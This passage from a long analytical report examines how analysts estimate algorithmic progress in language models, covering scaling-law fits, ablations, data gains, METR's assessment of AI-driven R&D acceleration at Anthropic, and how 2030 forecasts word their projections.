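The estimated gain depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models give k = 0.20 and a gain of 4x a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give k = 0.12 and a gain of 20x a year. A lower k means that extra compute helps less, so algorithms must account for more of the improvement. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

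The central estimate also depends on which models the analyst follows. It is 6x for the most capable models at each date and 9x for those with the best algorithms.

### Removing innovations one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues trained their own models, so they knew exactly how much compute each one used. In ablation experiments, they removed or replaced one component at a time and measured how much worse the result was. They tested the components that had changed most since 2017, such as the optimiser, which adjusts the weights, and the way the model represents word order. They also compared the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, with its predecessor, the LSTM.

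Most changes cut compute by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual savings gives 21.7x, but a model with every change needed only 7.9x less compute than the LSTM, because the improvements overlap. Gundlach and colleagues then multiplied the 7.9x by estimates from other research for changes they hadn't tested: 2x for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token, 3x for better data, and about 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens. This gives a total of about 76x. Ho and colleagues' 2024 fit implies 22,000x over roughly the same decade, nearly 300 times as much.

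Gundlach and colleagues explain most of this gap by scale. When they trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes, the Transformer needed 7.9x less compute to reach an easy loss target and 29x less to reach a harder one. The later changes to the Transformer showed no such growth. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, gives these gains:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
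|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352x |
| Correcting the balance between model size and data | 3.7x |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6x |
| Total, before rounding | 3,360x |

The first two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The correction in the second row came in 2022, when the Chinchilla scaling law replaced the one from 2020. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake lasted so long partly because it did little harm until training runs became very large.

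The small-scale measurements are fairly solid, but the 3,360x estimate is much less certain. The largest Transformer tested had only 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers about five powers of ten in compute, so an error of 0.1 in the exponent that relates the gain to compute changes the estimate by a factor of 3.2. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930x, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Researchers have also spent far less effort on scaling LSTMs than Transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The finding that two changes dominate is more robust, since it held when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25% either way.

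### Why the rate depends on scale

If an algorithm's benefit grows with compute, measured efficiency can rise every year without any new algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, each time with more compute. The developer's measured efficiency rises 63% a year if the baseline is an LSTM, but stays at twice the baseline if the comparison is with an ordinary Transformer.

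The advantage over the LSTM grows 63% a year because compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues assume that compute grows 4.1x a year, and 4.1^0.35 ≈ 1.63, so the advantage must grow roughly as the 0.35 power of compute. If compute stopped growing, the 63% would fall to zero.

The same experiments can support very different annual rates. All the efficiency gains together come to about 2.1x a year from 2012 to 2023. The gains that don't depend on scale come to 2.6x over the whole period, or about 9% a year. A projection that assumes no compute growth should start from the lower rate.

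AI companies probably compare their new methods with last year's rather than with a design from 2012, which makes the problem smaller. Davidson illustrates the problem with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the gain is 3.3x. The company could instead test the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale. If the older methods need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5x. Davidson guesses that rumours of gains of 10x a year come from the first calculation, and wants companies to publish both figures.

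### Better data and larger teachers

Much of what analysts credit to algorithms may come from better data. Epoch AI points out that if efficiency improved 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier, although their designs are not very different. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, the researcher Beren Millidge objects to calling all progress not explained by compute "algorithmic progress".

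*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested this by training combinations of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. In runs of up to 10^19 FLOP, newer data reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12, and newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. Independent gains would multiply to a factor of 44, so these improvements also overlap.

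Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which can absorb a lot of mediocre text. Many design changes also made very large runs stable or affordable, a benefit that small experiments can't show. The result is good evidence about small models but could well differ at 10^26 FLOP.

Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's output, also makes efficiency harder to measure. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capability with 3% of its training compute. The small model looks about 33 times as efficient if only its own training is counted, but a developer that had to train both would use 103% of the larger model's training compute. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their 2025 estimate for this reason, although outsiders often can't tell which models are distilled.

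A developer that can use someone else's model as the teacher does save compute. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* measures how quickly others can reduce the training compute needed to reproduce an existing capability. For each of twelve score levels on a benchmark index, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The median gain from 2023 to 2025 was 16x a year, and a weighted average was 57x. Individual levels ranged from 2x to about 30,000x, so neither summary is precise. The author expected 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

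### Post-training and longer answers

Estimates based on pretraining loss leave out any gains from what developers do after pretraining. According to figures that 机器之心 reports from Kaplan's article, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a pretraining loss of 0.904 and o3 had 0.902, but the three models scored 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Measuring efficiency by loss would therefore show almost no progress from GPT-4o to o3, even though their index scores show a great deal.

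METR found that since early 2026, OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling 4 to 10 times as fast as before, while the capability index showed no comparable acceleration.

Some of the improvement in reasoning models comes from compute used to answer questions, which the user pays for. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, but at a much higher cost per answer. Suppose two models took the same compute to train, and the second scores higher because it writes ten times as much before answering. The second looks more efficient when measured by training compute, but it may be the more expensive way to reach a given score for a customer who asks millions of questions.

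Efficiency estimates also depend on the benchmark. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest score attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, the limit estimated from earlier models still described later ones well, which suggests little gain in efficiency among the top-scoring models. In mathematical reasoning, the limit kept rising.

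The published rates therefore measure different things:

| Source | What stays fixed | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, gains that don't depend on scale | Loss | 1.09x |
| Patel and Han | Score on easy benchmarks, small models | 1.57x |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all gains | Loss, extrapolated to 2023 compute | 2.1x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss | 2.7x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability index | 6x |
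| *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* | Benchmark index, including post-training | 16x to 57x |

Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency improves 10x a year across all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. That rate is reasonable for projecting the leading models if compute keeps growing. A forecast of how soon a small company could copy today's best model should probably use a higher rate.

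### How errors in compute carry over

An analyst who overestimates a new model's training compute will underestimate its algorithmic efficiency by the same factor. If last year's methods would have needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP to match this year's model, and outsiders think the new model took three times as much compute as it did, they will calculate an efficiency gain one-third the size of the true one.

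| | With the estimated compute | With the true compute |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| This year's model | 10^26 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Growth in compute | 5x | 1.7x |
| Gain in algorithmic efficiency | 3x | 9x |
| Growth in effective compute | 15x | 15x |

The total doesn't change, because it depends on how capable the new model is. Only the division between compute and algorithms does.

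As with compute growth, an error affects the measured rate only if it changes over time. If the overestimate grew from nothing to a factor of three over six years, a measured gain of 3x a year should have been 3.6x. If it grew by that much in two years, the true gain during those years was 5.2x a year.

This problem affects the capability-index method and the catch-up estimates because both rely on outsiders' compute figures. It is much less serious for the 2024 scaling-law fit, which used reported model and dataset sizes, and it doesn't affect Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

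### Has algorithmic progress dominated?

In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been so rapid in recent years that it was the main source of growth in model capabilities. According to 机器之心, Kaplan concludes that pretraining loss is a much better indicator of a model's capability than total training compute.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a pretraining loss of 0.279, but their scores on the company's index rose from 130 to 140.5. By November 2026, Fable 5.2 had reached 179.4, in a year when most of Anthropic's releases used less than 10^26 FLOP. Without compute figures for each model, outsiders can't calculate the exact share of these gains that came from algorithms.

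It is still possible to estimate roughly how much of the improvement came from compute. On Epoch AI's version of the index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and Fable 5.2 scores 174. With Ho and colleagues' average value of k, ten times as much compute adds about 9 points, so compute alone would have had to grow by 4.8 powers of ten to produce that gain. Suppose Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 10^25 FLOP to train and Fable 5.2 took 10^27, which is probably generous, since the largest known run took half that. Compute would then explain two of the 4.8 powers of ten, or 42%, and algorithms, data and post-training would explain the rest. With the values of k from Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, compute's share would be 50% and 30% respectively. The calculation assumes that extra compute improved Anthropic's models as much as it improved Meta's in 2023 and 2024. If Anthropic's newer methods benefit more from scale,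 compute explains a larger share.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It attributes a factor of almost 5,000 at the frontier to compute and only 7.5 to algorithmic improvements that developers share. On a logarithmic scale, compute contributes about four times as much as these shared improvements. The paper came out in February 2026, before most of the releases that Kaplan describes. If it relied on compute figures that were too high for efficient developers, it would have overstated compute's contribution.

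Both findings could be right, but about different companies. The same paper found that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach a given capability. If Anthropic is near the efficient end of that range, algorithms could have accounted for most of its progress while compute mattered more for its rivals. Kaplan's evidence is therefore strong for Anthropic but weaker for the industry as a whole.

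Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. So a company could owe most of its recent gains to better algorithms and still have needed enormous amounts of compute to find those algorithms.

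## Whether algorithmic gains will continue

Published rates of algorithmic progress come from years when AI developers kept hiring researchers and giving them more chips for experiments. An analyst who extends such a rate to 2030 assumes that the number of researchers and the supply of chips will keep growing, or that AI will do enough of the research to make up for any shortfall. The analyst also assumes that new ideas won't be much harder to find than the ones already in use.

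### A model of research

Economists often describe this process with a short equation:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ / A^β

A is algorithmic efficiency, I is research input (researchers' work combined with compute for experiments), and θ is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much faster progress gets when research input rises. It is below 1 if extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β sets how much harder improvement becomes as efficiency rises. Improvement gets harder because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first.

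Progress keeps a steady pace only if I^λ grows as fast as A^β. If research input grows at a constant rate, efficiency therefore settles at

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of I

The ratio λ/β, usually written r, measures the returns to research. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses it to distinguish accelerating progress from slowing progress. Suppose AI systems did all the research and their efficiency doubled. The same chips could then run twice as many AI researchers, so research input would double. If r is 1, the next doubling of efficiency would take as long as the last. It would take less time if r is above 1 and more time if r is below 1.

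The table assumes that λ is 1 and ignores the need for experiments.

| r | Research input needed to keep pace when efficiency doubles | Time to the next doubling if AI does all the research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 8.7x | 4.4 times as long |
| 0.8 | 2.4x | 19% longer |
| 1.25 | 1.7x | 13% shorter |
| 4 | 1.2x | 41% shorter |

The lowest value is an estimate for economy-wide productivity, which *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) examines. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 1.25 for software, based on fields such as computer vision and computer chess. Its uncertainty range for β is roughly tenfold, so r could be above or below 1. The values 0.8 and 4 are illustrative.

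The speed of any acceleration also depends on λ. *GATE* sets λ at 0.4. At that value, with r still at 1.25, each doubling takes only about 5% less time than the one before.

These estimates are fragile because nobody records research input directly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that compute and software improved together in the past, so an estimate of r may credit researchers with gains that came from extra compute. Suppose efficiency tripled every year while research staff grew 1.6x and experimental compute grew 4x. An analyst who counted only staff would get an r of 2.3, well above the threshold for runaway progress. With staff and compute weighted equally, research input grew 2.5x a year and r is 1.2. Only half of that comes from labour, so AI that multiplied labour alone would have an effective r of 0.6, and progress would slow.

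The equation is also an assumption. *Estimating Idea Production* finds that the data behind the economy-wide figure don't establish that λ is anywhere near 1, and that anyone who rejects this premise has little reason to trust the 0.32.

### The case for a slowdown

Much of the past progress may have come from a few unusually good ideas. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for most of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. Two events are a poor basis for predicting when the next large idea will come, and it could come early, so this record is a better argument for uncertainty than for decline.

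A stronger reason to expect a slowdown is that some algorithmic gains depend on training runs getting larger. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was a factor of about 77 at the scale of 2017 training runs and several hundred at the scale of 2023 runs. Gains of this kind would stop if runs stopped growing.

Experiments also need more compute as models grow, if researchers have to test ideas at close to full size. If a developer's largest run grows 4x a year and its research compute grows 3x, it can run a quarter fewer full-size experiments each year.

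### Can researchers replace chips?

AI that does research adds labour but not compute. How much that helps depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two, written σ. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, a developer trying to keep costs down raises its ratio of compute to staff by σ%. Labour and compute are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

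*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the conditions under which AI that can fully replace human researchers would cause runaway growth with a fixed number of chips. The table lists these conditions and the effect of ten times as much labour when labour and compute have equal weight.

| σ | Research input with 10x labour | Condition for runaway growth |
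|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Improvements get easier as efficiency rises |
| 0.5 | 1.8x, and never more than 2x | Improvements get easier as efficiency rises |
| 1 | 3.2x | r above 2 |
| 2.58 | 4.6x | r above 1 |

Whitfill and Wu consider the condition in the top two rows implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off runaway growth without AI. The threshold of 2 in the third row depends on weighting labour and compute equally. Whitfill cites a report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. On those figures, labour's share is 41%, which raises the threshold to 2.4, nearly twice the value of r in *GATE*.

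Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly records for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. That gives a σ of 2.58, so labour and compute look like good substitutes.

They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies still shifted spending away from staff. With this change, their estimate of σ is −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

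Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on one report about OpenAI, that it was always a third of training compute. That assumption makes the number of frontier-size experiments the same for every company and year, and they warn that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result. Comparing the two estimates still shows that the underlying disagreement is about whether researchers must test ideas at close to full size.

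In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson argues that labour can probably replace compute more easily in AI research than economists have found for inputs in other fields. If so, there is a good chance that a shortage of compute would slow an acceleration only in its late stages. Researchers could learn to extrapolate better from small experiments, run experiments with less compute, or look for improvements that need no experiments. History is also evidence against a fixed need for raw compute. Since 2012, compute for experiments has grown by many more powers of ten than the research workforce, so if research needed the two in fixed proportions, one of them would have been nearly worthless at the start or end of the period. But this argument doesn't rule out a bottleneck in the number of frontier-size experiments, because each of those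 has also come to need more compute.

Whitfill accepts that σ may change over time. If it fell below 1 as AI labour grew, progress could accelerate for a while and then stall, and data from the early phase would not reveal the limit.

### METR's measurements at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data included scores for unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves (Lorica,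 *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its rivals may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

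Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. A faster trend fits better when the unreleased internal models are included. But the 1.9 figure is a ratio of two slopes, so it still depends on the assumption that a point on the index represents the same amount of capability before and after October 2025.

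Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. The link between such tasks and ordinary work is uncertain, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. That matches the factor of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues calculated for AI's help alone. METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster and so cannot explain the acceleration, but it thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

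The arrival of reasoning models, which Epoch AI credits with the 2024 acceleration, can't explain a change after October 2025 because these models first appeared during METR's baseline period. A later expansion of reinforcement learning could still explain some of that change.

Anthropic's own code provides a separate check. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and calculates that a researcher's output rose by a factor of

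8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The result hardly depends on whether code can substitute for other research work. If code is a poor substitute, coding must have become about 23 times as fast for code output to rise so much, and that speed-up would leave researchers plenty of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, a speed-up of about five times would be enough, because researchers would have moved most of their time into coding.

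Progress depends on compute as well as researchers, so Kwa gives labour a weight of 0.55, a figure taken from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. A 2.8x gain per researcher would then make overall progress 2.8^0.55 ≈ 1.8 times as fast, close to the 1.7 implied by METR's figures. That agreement may be partly luck, because AI tends to write more lines of code than a person would for the same job. Kwa's rough correction for this lowers the gain per researcher to about 2x, which makes overall progress 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast.

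Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the other direction, inferring research labour from the pace of capability gains, and gets a much larger figure. Growth in training compute hasn't sped up, so if capabilities are improving twice as fast, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must have increased by the square of that, or 4x to 9x. Cotra guesses that today's figure is about 10x, because the faster pace has also been using up the easy ideas.

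Anthropic's staff informally report about 12x, which Cotra considers a surprisingly good match, but such reports are weak support. METR (2026) concluded in May that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* similarly objected that Anthropic hadn't explained what it asked or how long people spent answering. In one METR trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

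Kwa's 2.8x and Cotra's 10x differ partly because Kwa used data from several months earlier and assumed that AI helped only with coding. They also differ because little can be inferred from the public evidence about the speed-up in labour, even if the overall doubling is right.

### What the measurements imply about next year

METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers told METR that they saw "signs of life". METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but it published no forecasts for future models.

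Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on r and σ, which METR's assessment doesn't publicly estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one that AI can keep going without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Anthropic's compute was growing throughout the period METR studied, so the doubling doesn't test whether the acceleration is self-sustaining.

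If AI has kept progress at twice the old pace for months, that is some evidence for compounding. In the research model, the effect of a single boost to research input fades because ideas get harder to find, so AI's contribution has probably been growing to sustain that pace.

Expert predictions have also been too low so far. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

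### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose only that the redactions included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. So outsiders can examine the index scores, but not METR's reasons for attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI or for seeing no bottleneck ahead.

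Readers have to rely on METR's judgement for those conclusions, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety work.

Anthropic says the redacted information could speed up other developers. In November, the chair of the UK House of Commons' business committee asked about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland office, replied in December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee an unredacted version. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

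An earlier case shows that leaving out details can change the message. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

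### If compute growth slows

Less money for chips would slow algorithmic progress as well as training runs. Kwa's July note puts compute growth at about 3x a year. With a weight of 0.45 on compute, this growth alone multiplies research input by 3^0.45 ≈ 1.6 a year. Suppose research labour grows 1.5x a year, r is 1.25, and training and experiments keep constant shares of the compute.

| Growth per year | Compute growing 3x | Compute growing 1.5x |
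|---|---|---|
| Research input | 2.0x | 1.5x |
| Algorithmic efficiency, in the long run | 2.5x | 1.7x |
| Effective compute | 7.4x | 2.5x |

An analyst who slowed compute growth to 1.5x a year but left algorithmic progress at 2.5x would project effective compute growth of 3.7x a year, instead of the 2.5x that would result if algorithmic progress slowed too. After four years at these rates, the projected total would be nearly five times too high. The error would be smaller at first because algorithmic progress takes time to slow down, but gains that depend on growing scale would shrink sooner.

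On these assumptions, AI could make up for the lost experiments, but research labour would have to grow about 2.6x a year instead of 1.5x. If labour and experiments are strong complements, no amount of labour would be enough. AI systems that do research also run on the same kinds of chips as the experiments, so a chip shortage would limit both.

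## How published AI assessments word their projections

Few ministers read METR's test results or search Epoch AI's database. They read assessments that summarise such work, so they depend on the wording of those assessments to tell a measurement from a guess.

Four recent assessments look ahead to 2030. Bengio and colleagues wrote the 2026 International AI Safety Report with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios for the OECD in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* is a safety plan rather than a forecast, but it depends on premises about AI progress and defends each one.

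The table sorts some phrases from these documents. "Data" includes estimates and trend fits.

| Source | Phrase | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | "training compute has grown about 5x per year" | Data |
| Bengio and colleagues | "technically feasible until around 2030" | Result of an earlier study, used here as an assumption |
| Hobbs and colleagues | "speed up by 10% for each doubling" | Assumption |
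| Government Office for Science | "Progress slowed after 2028 under compute constraints" | Assumption, written as history |
| Government Office for Science | "AI capabilities will continue to increase" | Result |
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | "no clear evidence that algorithmic efficiency gains should diverge" | Assumption |

### Careful sentences, inconsistent numbers

Bengio and colleagues word their main projection well, stating the condition (capabilities keep improving at the current rate) before the result (software tasks of several days by 2030). They also separate what is feasible from what will happen by saying that nobody knows whether investment will continue at the present level.

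The chapter gives inconsistent figures for the growth in training compute by 2030. Its summary says 125-fold, while its main text says about 3,000-fold. At 5x a year, the first would take three years and the second five, so the two figures probably assume the same growth rate over different periods. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, they give 1.3 × 10^28 and 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Someone who reads only the summary will therefore expect the largest training run of 2030 to be about 24 times smaller than the main text implies.

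The range of 2x to 6x a year for algorithmic efficiency originally expressed the uncertainty around a single past rate, which Ho and colleagues put at about 3x, but in the summary it is a projection for the years to 2030. According to a later passage, progress at the upper bound would cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 10 to 100 by 2030, but four years at 6x would cut it by a factor of about 1,300. A factor of 10 to 100 over four years corresponds to 1.8x to 3.2x a year, near the bottom of the range.

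The word "reliably" also carries an unstated assumption about what success rate is high enough. In the report's opening list of developments, Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can reliably complete some half-hour programming tasks, by which they mean an 80% success rate. Many pages later, they warn that 80% is probably too low for unsupervised use in many professions.

The assessments report "little expert consensus" on the overall trajectory, without saying how many experts hold each view. They are more specific about whether AI progress could soon pack six years of advances into two. In a pilot survey, the median probability was 20% among AI experts and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with good forecasting records. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18% on the condition that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. This forecast states its condition,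 and readers can check it by watching for two years of progress at triple the earlier pace. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, which would be part of the way to tripling.

### Scenarios with their arithmetic in an annex

Hobbs and colleagues call their scenarios Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. They consider all four plausible and assign no probabilities. They used evidence up to October 2025. Bengio and colleagues reprint the scenarios with a historical parallel for each. For example, passenger aircraft stopped getting faster after about 1960, while DNA sequencing improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020. The parallels show that technologies have followed such paths before, but not which path AI is likely to follow.

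An annex gives each scenario its own rule for how METR's doubling time will change. The last column below applies each rule to GPT-5's 50% time horizon of 137 minutes in August 2025.

| Scenario | Rule | Horizon in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | One more doubling, then none | 4.6 hours |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | About 60 hours |
| Progress Continues | Every doubling takes seven months | About 700 hours |
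| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over a century of work |

Because the rules are explicit, anyone can compare them with events, and the lowest one failed almost at once. The paper came out in February 2026, the same month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The low end of METR's interval for that model, 5.3 hours, is already above the level at which the lowest rule had progress stalling until 2030. If Cotra's guess of over 100 hours by the end of 2026 is right, the leading models will pass the Progress Slows figure too.

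Neither result rules out a stall, and Hobbs and colleagues say that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau. But the number they attached to that scenario was wrong. The scenario descriptions in the main text list such numbers as indicative capabilities for mid-2030, and the annex gives the rules behind them.

The 10% in the last row is the figure that AI 2027 used, and the annex calls it "relatively arbitrary". The annex also shows that the future described in Progress Accelerates would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster than the last, in 2034 if each came 3% faster, and in 2037 with no acceleration. The extrapolations only supplemented interviews and a literature review, so the scenario doesn't depend on them alone. But the numerical support for choosing 2030 is weak.

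The annex can also mislead readers in two ways. It counts a month as 43,830 minutes, which includes every hour of the day and night, so a person working normal hours would need more than four months to do that much work. Its text also gives GPT-5's horizon as 217 minutes, apparently a misreading of 2 hours 17 minutes, although its table has the correct figure.

### Whose judgement it is

An assessment that gives no probabilities can still express a view. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine experts, whose expectations for 2030 matched the scenarios Progress Slows and Progress Continues. This suggests that the experts saw the two extreme scenarios as possible but not as the most likely. The fourth chapter reports these expectations, but the executive summary says only that the experts agreed that the evidence could not exclude any of the scenarios.

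Seven of the nine experts also helped guide the International AI Safety Report, Bengio as its chair and the other six as senior advisers. Bengio and colleagues, Hobbs and colleagues, and Google DeepMind all rely on Epoch AI's 2024 study for the claim that compute can keep growing, and on Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper for the rate of algorithmic progress. Agreement among these assessments is therefore little more than one piece of evidence.

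### Futures sold as a set

The Government Office for Science builds its AI scenarios from six "critical uncertainties", factors that are both important and hard to predict. They are AI capability, access to the best models, security, adoption, worker displacement and global cooperation. It scores each one from 1 to 5 in every scenario. Using only the highest and lowest scores would give 64 possible combinations. The document describes five scenarios, grouped into three levels of AI capability.

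A scenario of this kind combines many assumptions. In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because of limits on compute, data and current model designs. A market correction follows, populist parties campaign against AI, and defences against cyberattacks generally keep up with the attackers. In Open Frontier, AI reaches the same level of capability, but progress slows because a geopolitical conflict has disrupted supply chains. The narratives state all this with equal confidence, in the present and past tenses, so the wording doesn't show which parts are based on evidence and which the writers chose to make the scenarios differ.

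Adding detail to a story also makes it feel more likely, even though it lowers the story's probability. If six outcomes each had a 70% chance and were independent, the chance of all six would be 12%. Outcomes in a coherent story tend to occur together, which raises the figure, but the whole story can never be more likely than its least likely part.

The Government Office for Science says that the real future will mix elements of all five scenarios. It prints the scores for each factor and lists the three capability trajectories separately in an annex, so a careful reader can examine the factors separately. It also acknowledges that the scenarios assume more capable AI generally leads to wider adoption. High capability with low adoption is possible if laws or habits hold organisations back, but the scenarios mostly leave it out. A department that plans for these five scenarios could miss a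 future in which AI can do most office work but few offices use it.

Estimating likelihoods was outside the UK project's scope, but its choice of range implies judgments about them. Even the lowest capability score means AI "substantially more capable" than the systems of mid-2026, so the scenarios treat an immediate stall as too unlikely to plan for. Four months earlier, the OECD paper had called a plateau at about the existing level plausible. Excluding a stall may well be right, given how far time horizons had risen in the meantime. But the UK document says it makes no predictions, and this exclusion is a forecast, as is its first key finding, that capabilities will continue to increase.

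Users of scenarios supply their own probabilities. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios, it kept the three with advanced AI and dropped the two slower ones. It treated high capability as "a baseline assumption rather than a variable" because it mainly wanted to know how the health system would use advanced AI. That is a reasonable way to test a health service against heavy demands, but it turned AI capability, which the original document listed first among its uncertainties, into a fixed premise.

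### Premises as numbered claims

Google DeepMind's paper makes it much easier to see which claims depend on which premises. Its first premise is that developers will continue with the present approach, which combines growing amounts of compute and data with learning, search and better algorithms. The paper gives two reasons this premise could be false. The present approach might stop producing progress, or another might replace it. It answers each objection with three numbered claims.

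The first three claims move from past progress to future capability gains, and the stated confidence falls with each claim. The authors consider it strongly supported that compute, data and algorithmic efficiency drove past progress. They see solid evidence that all three can plausibly keep growing at recent rates for five years. They find only "reasonable support" for the claim that this growth will bring meaningful gains in capability.

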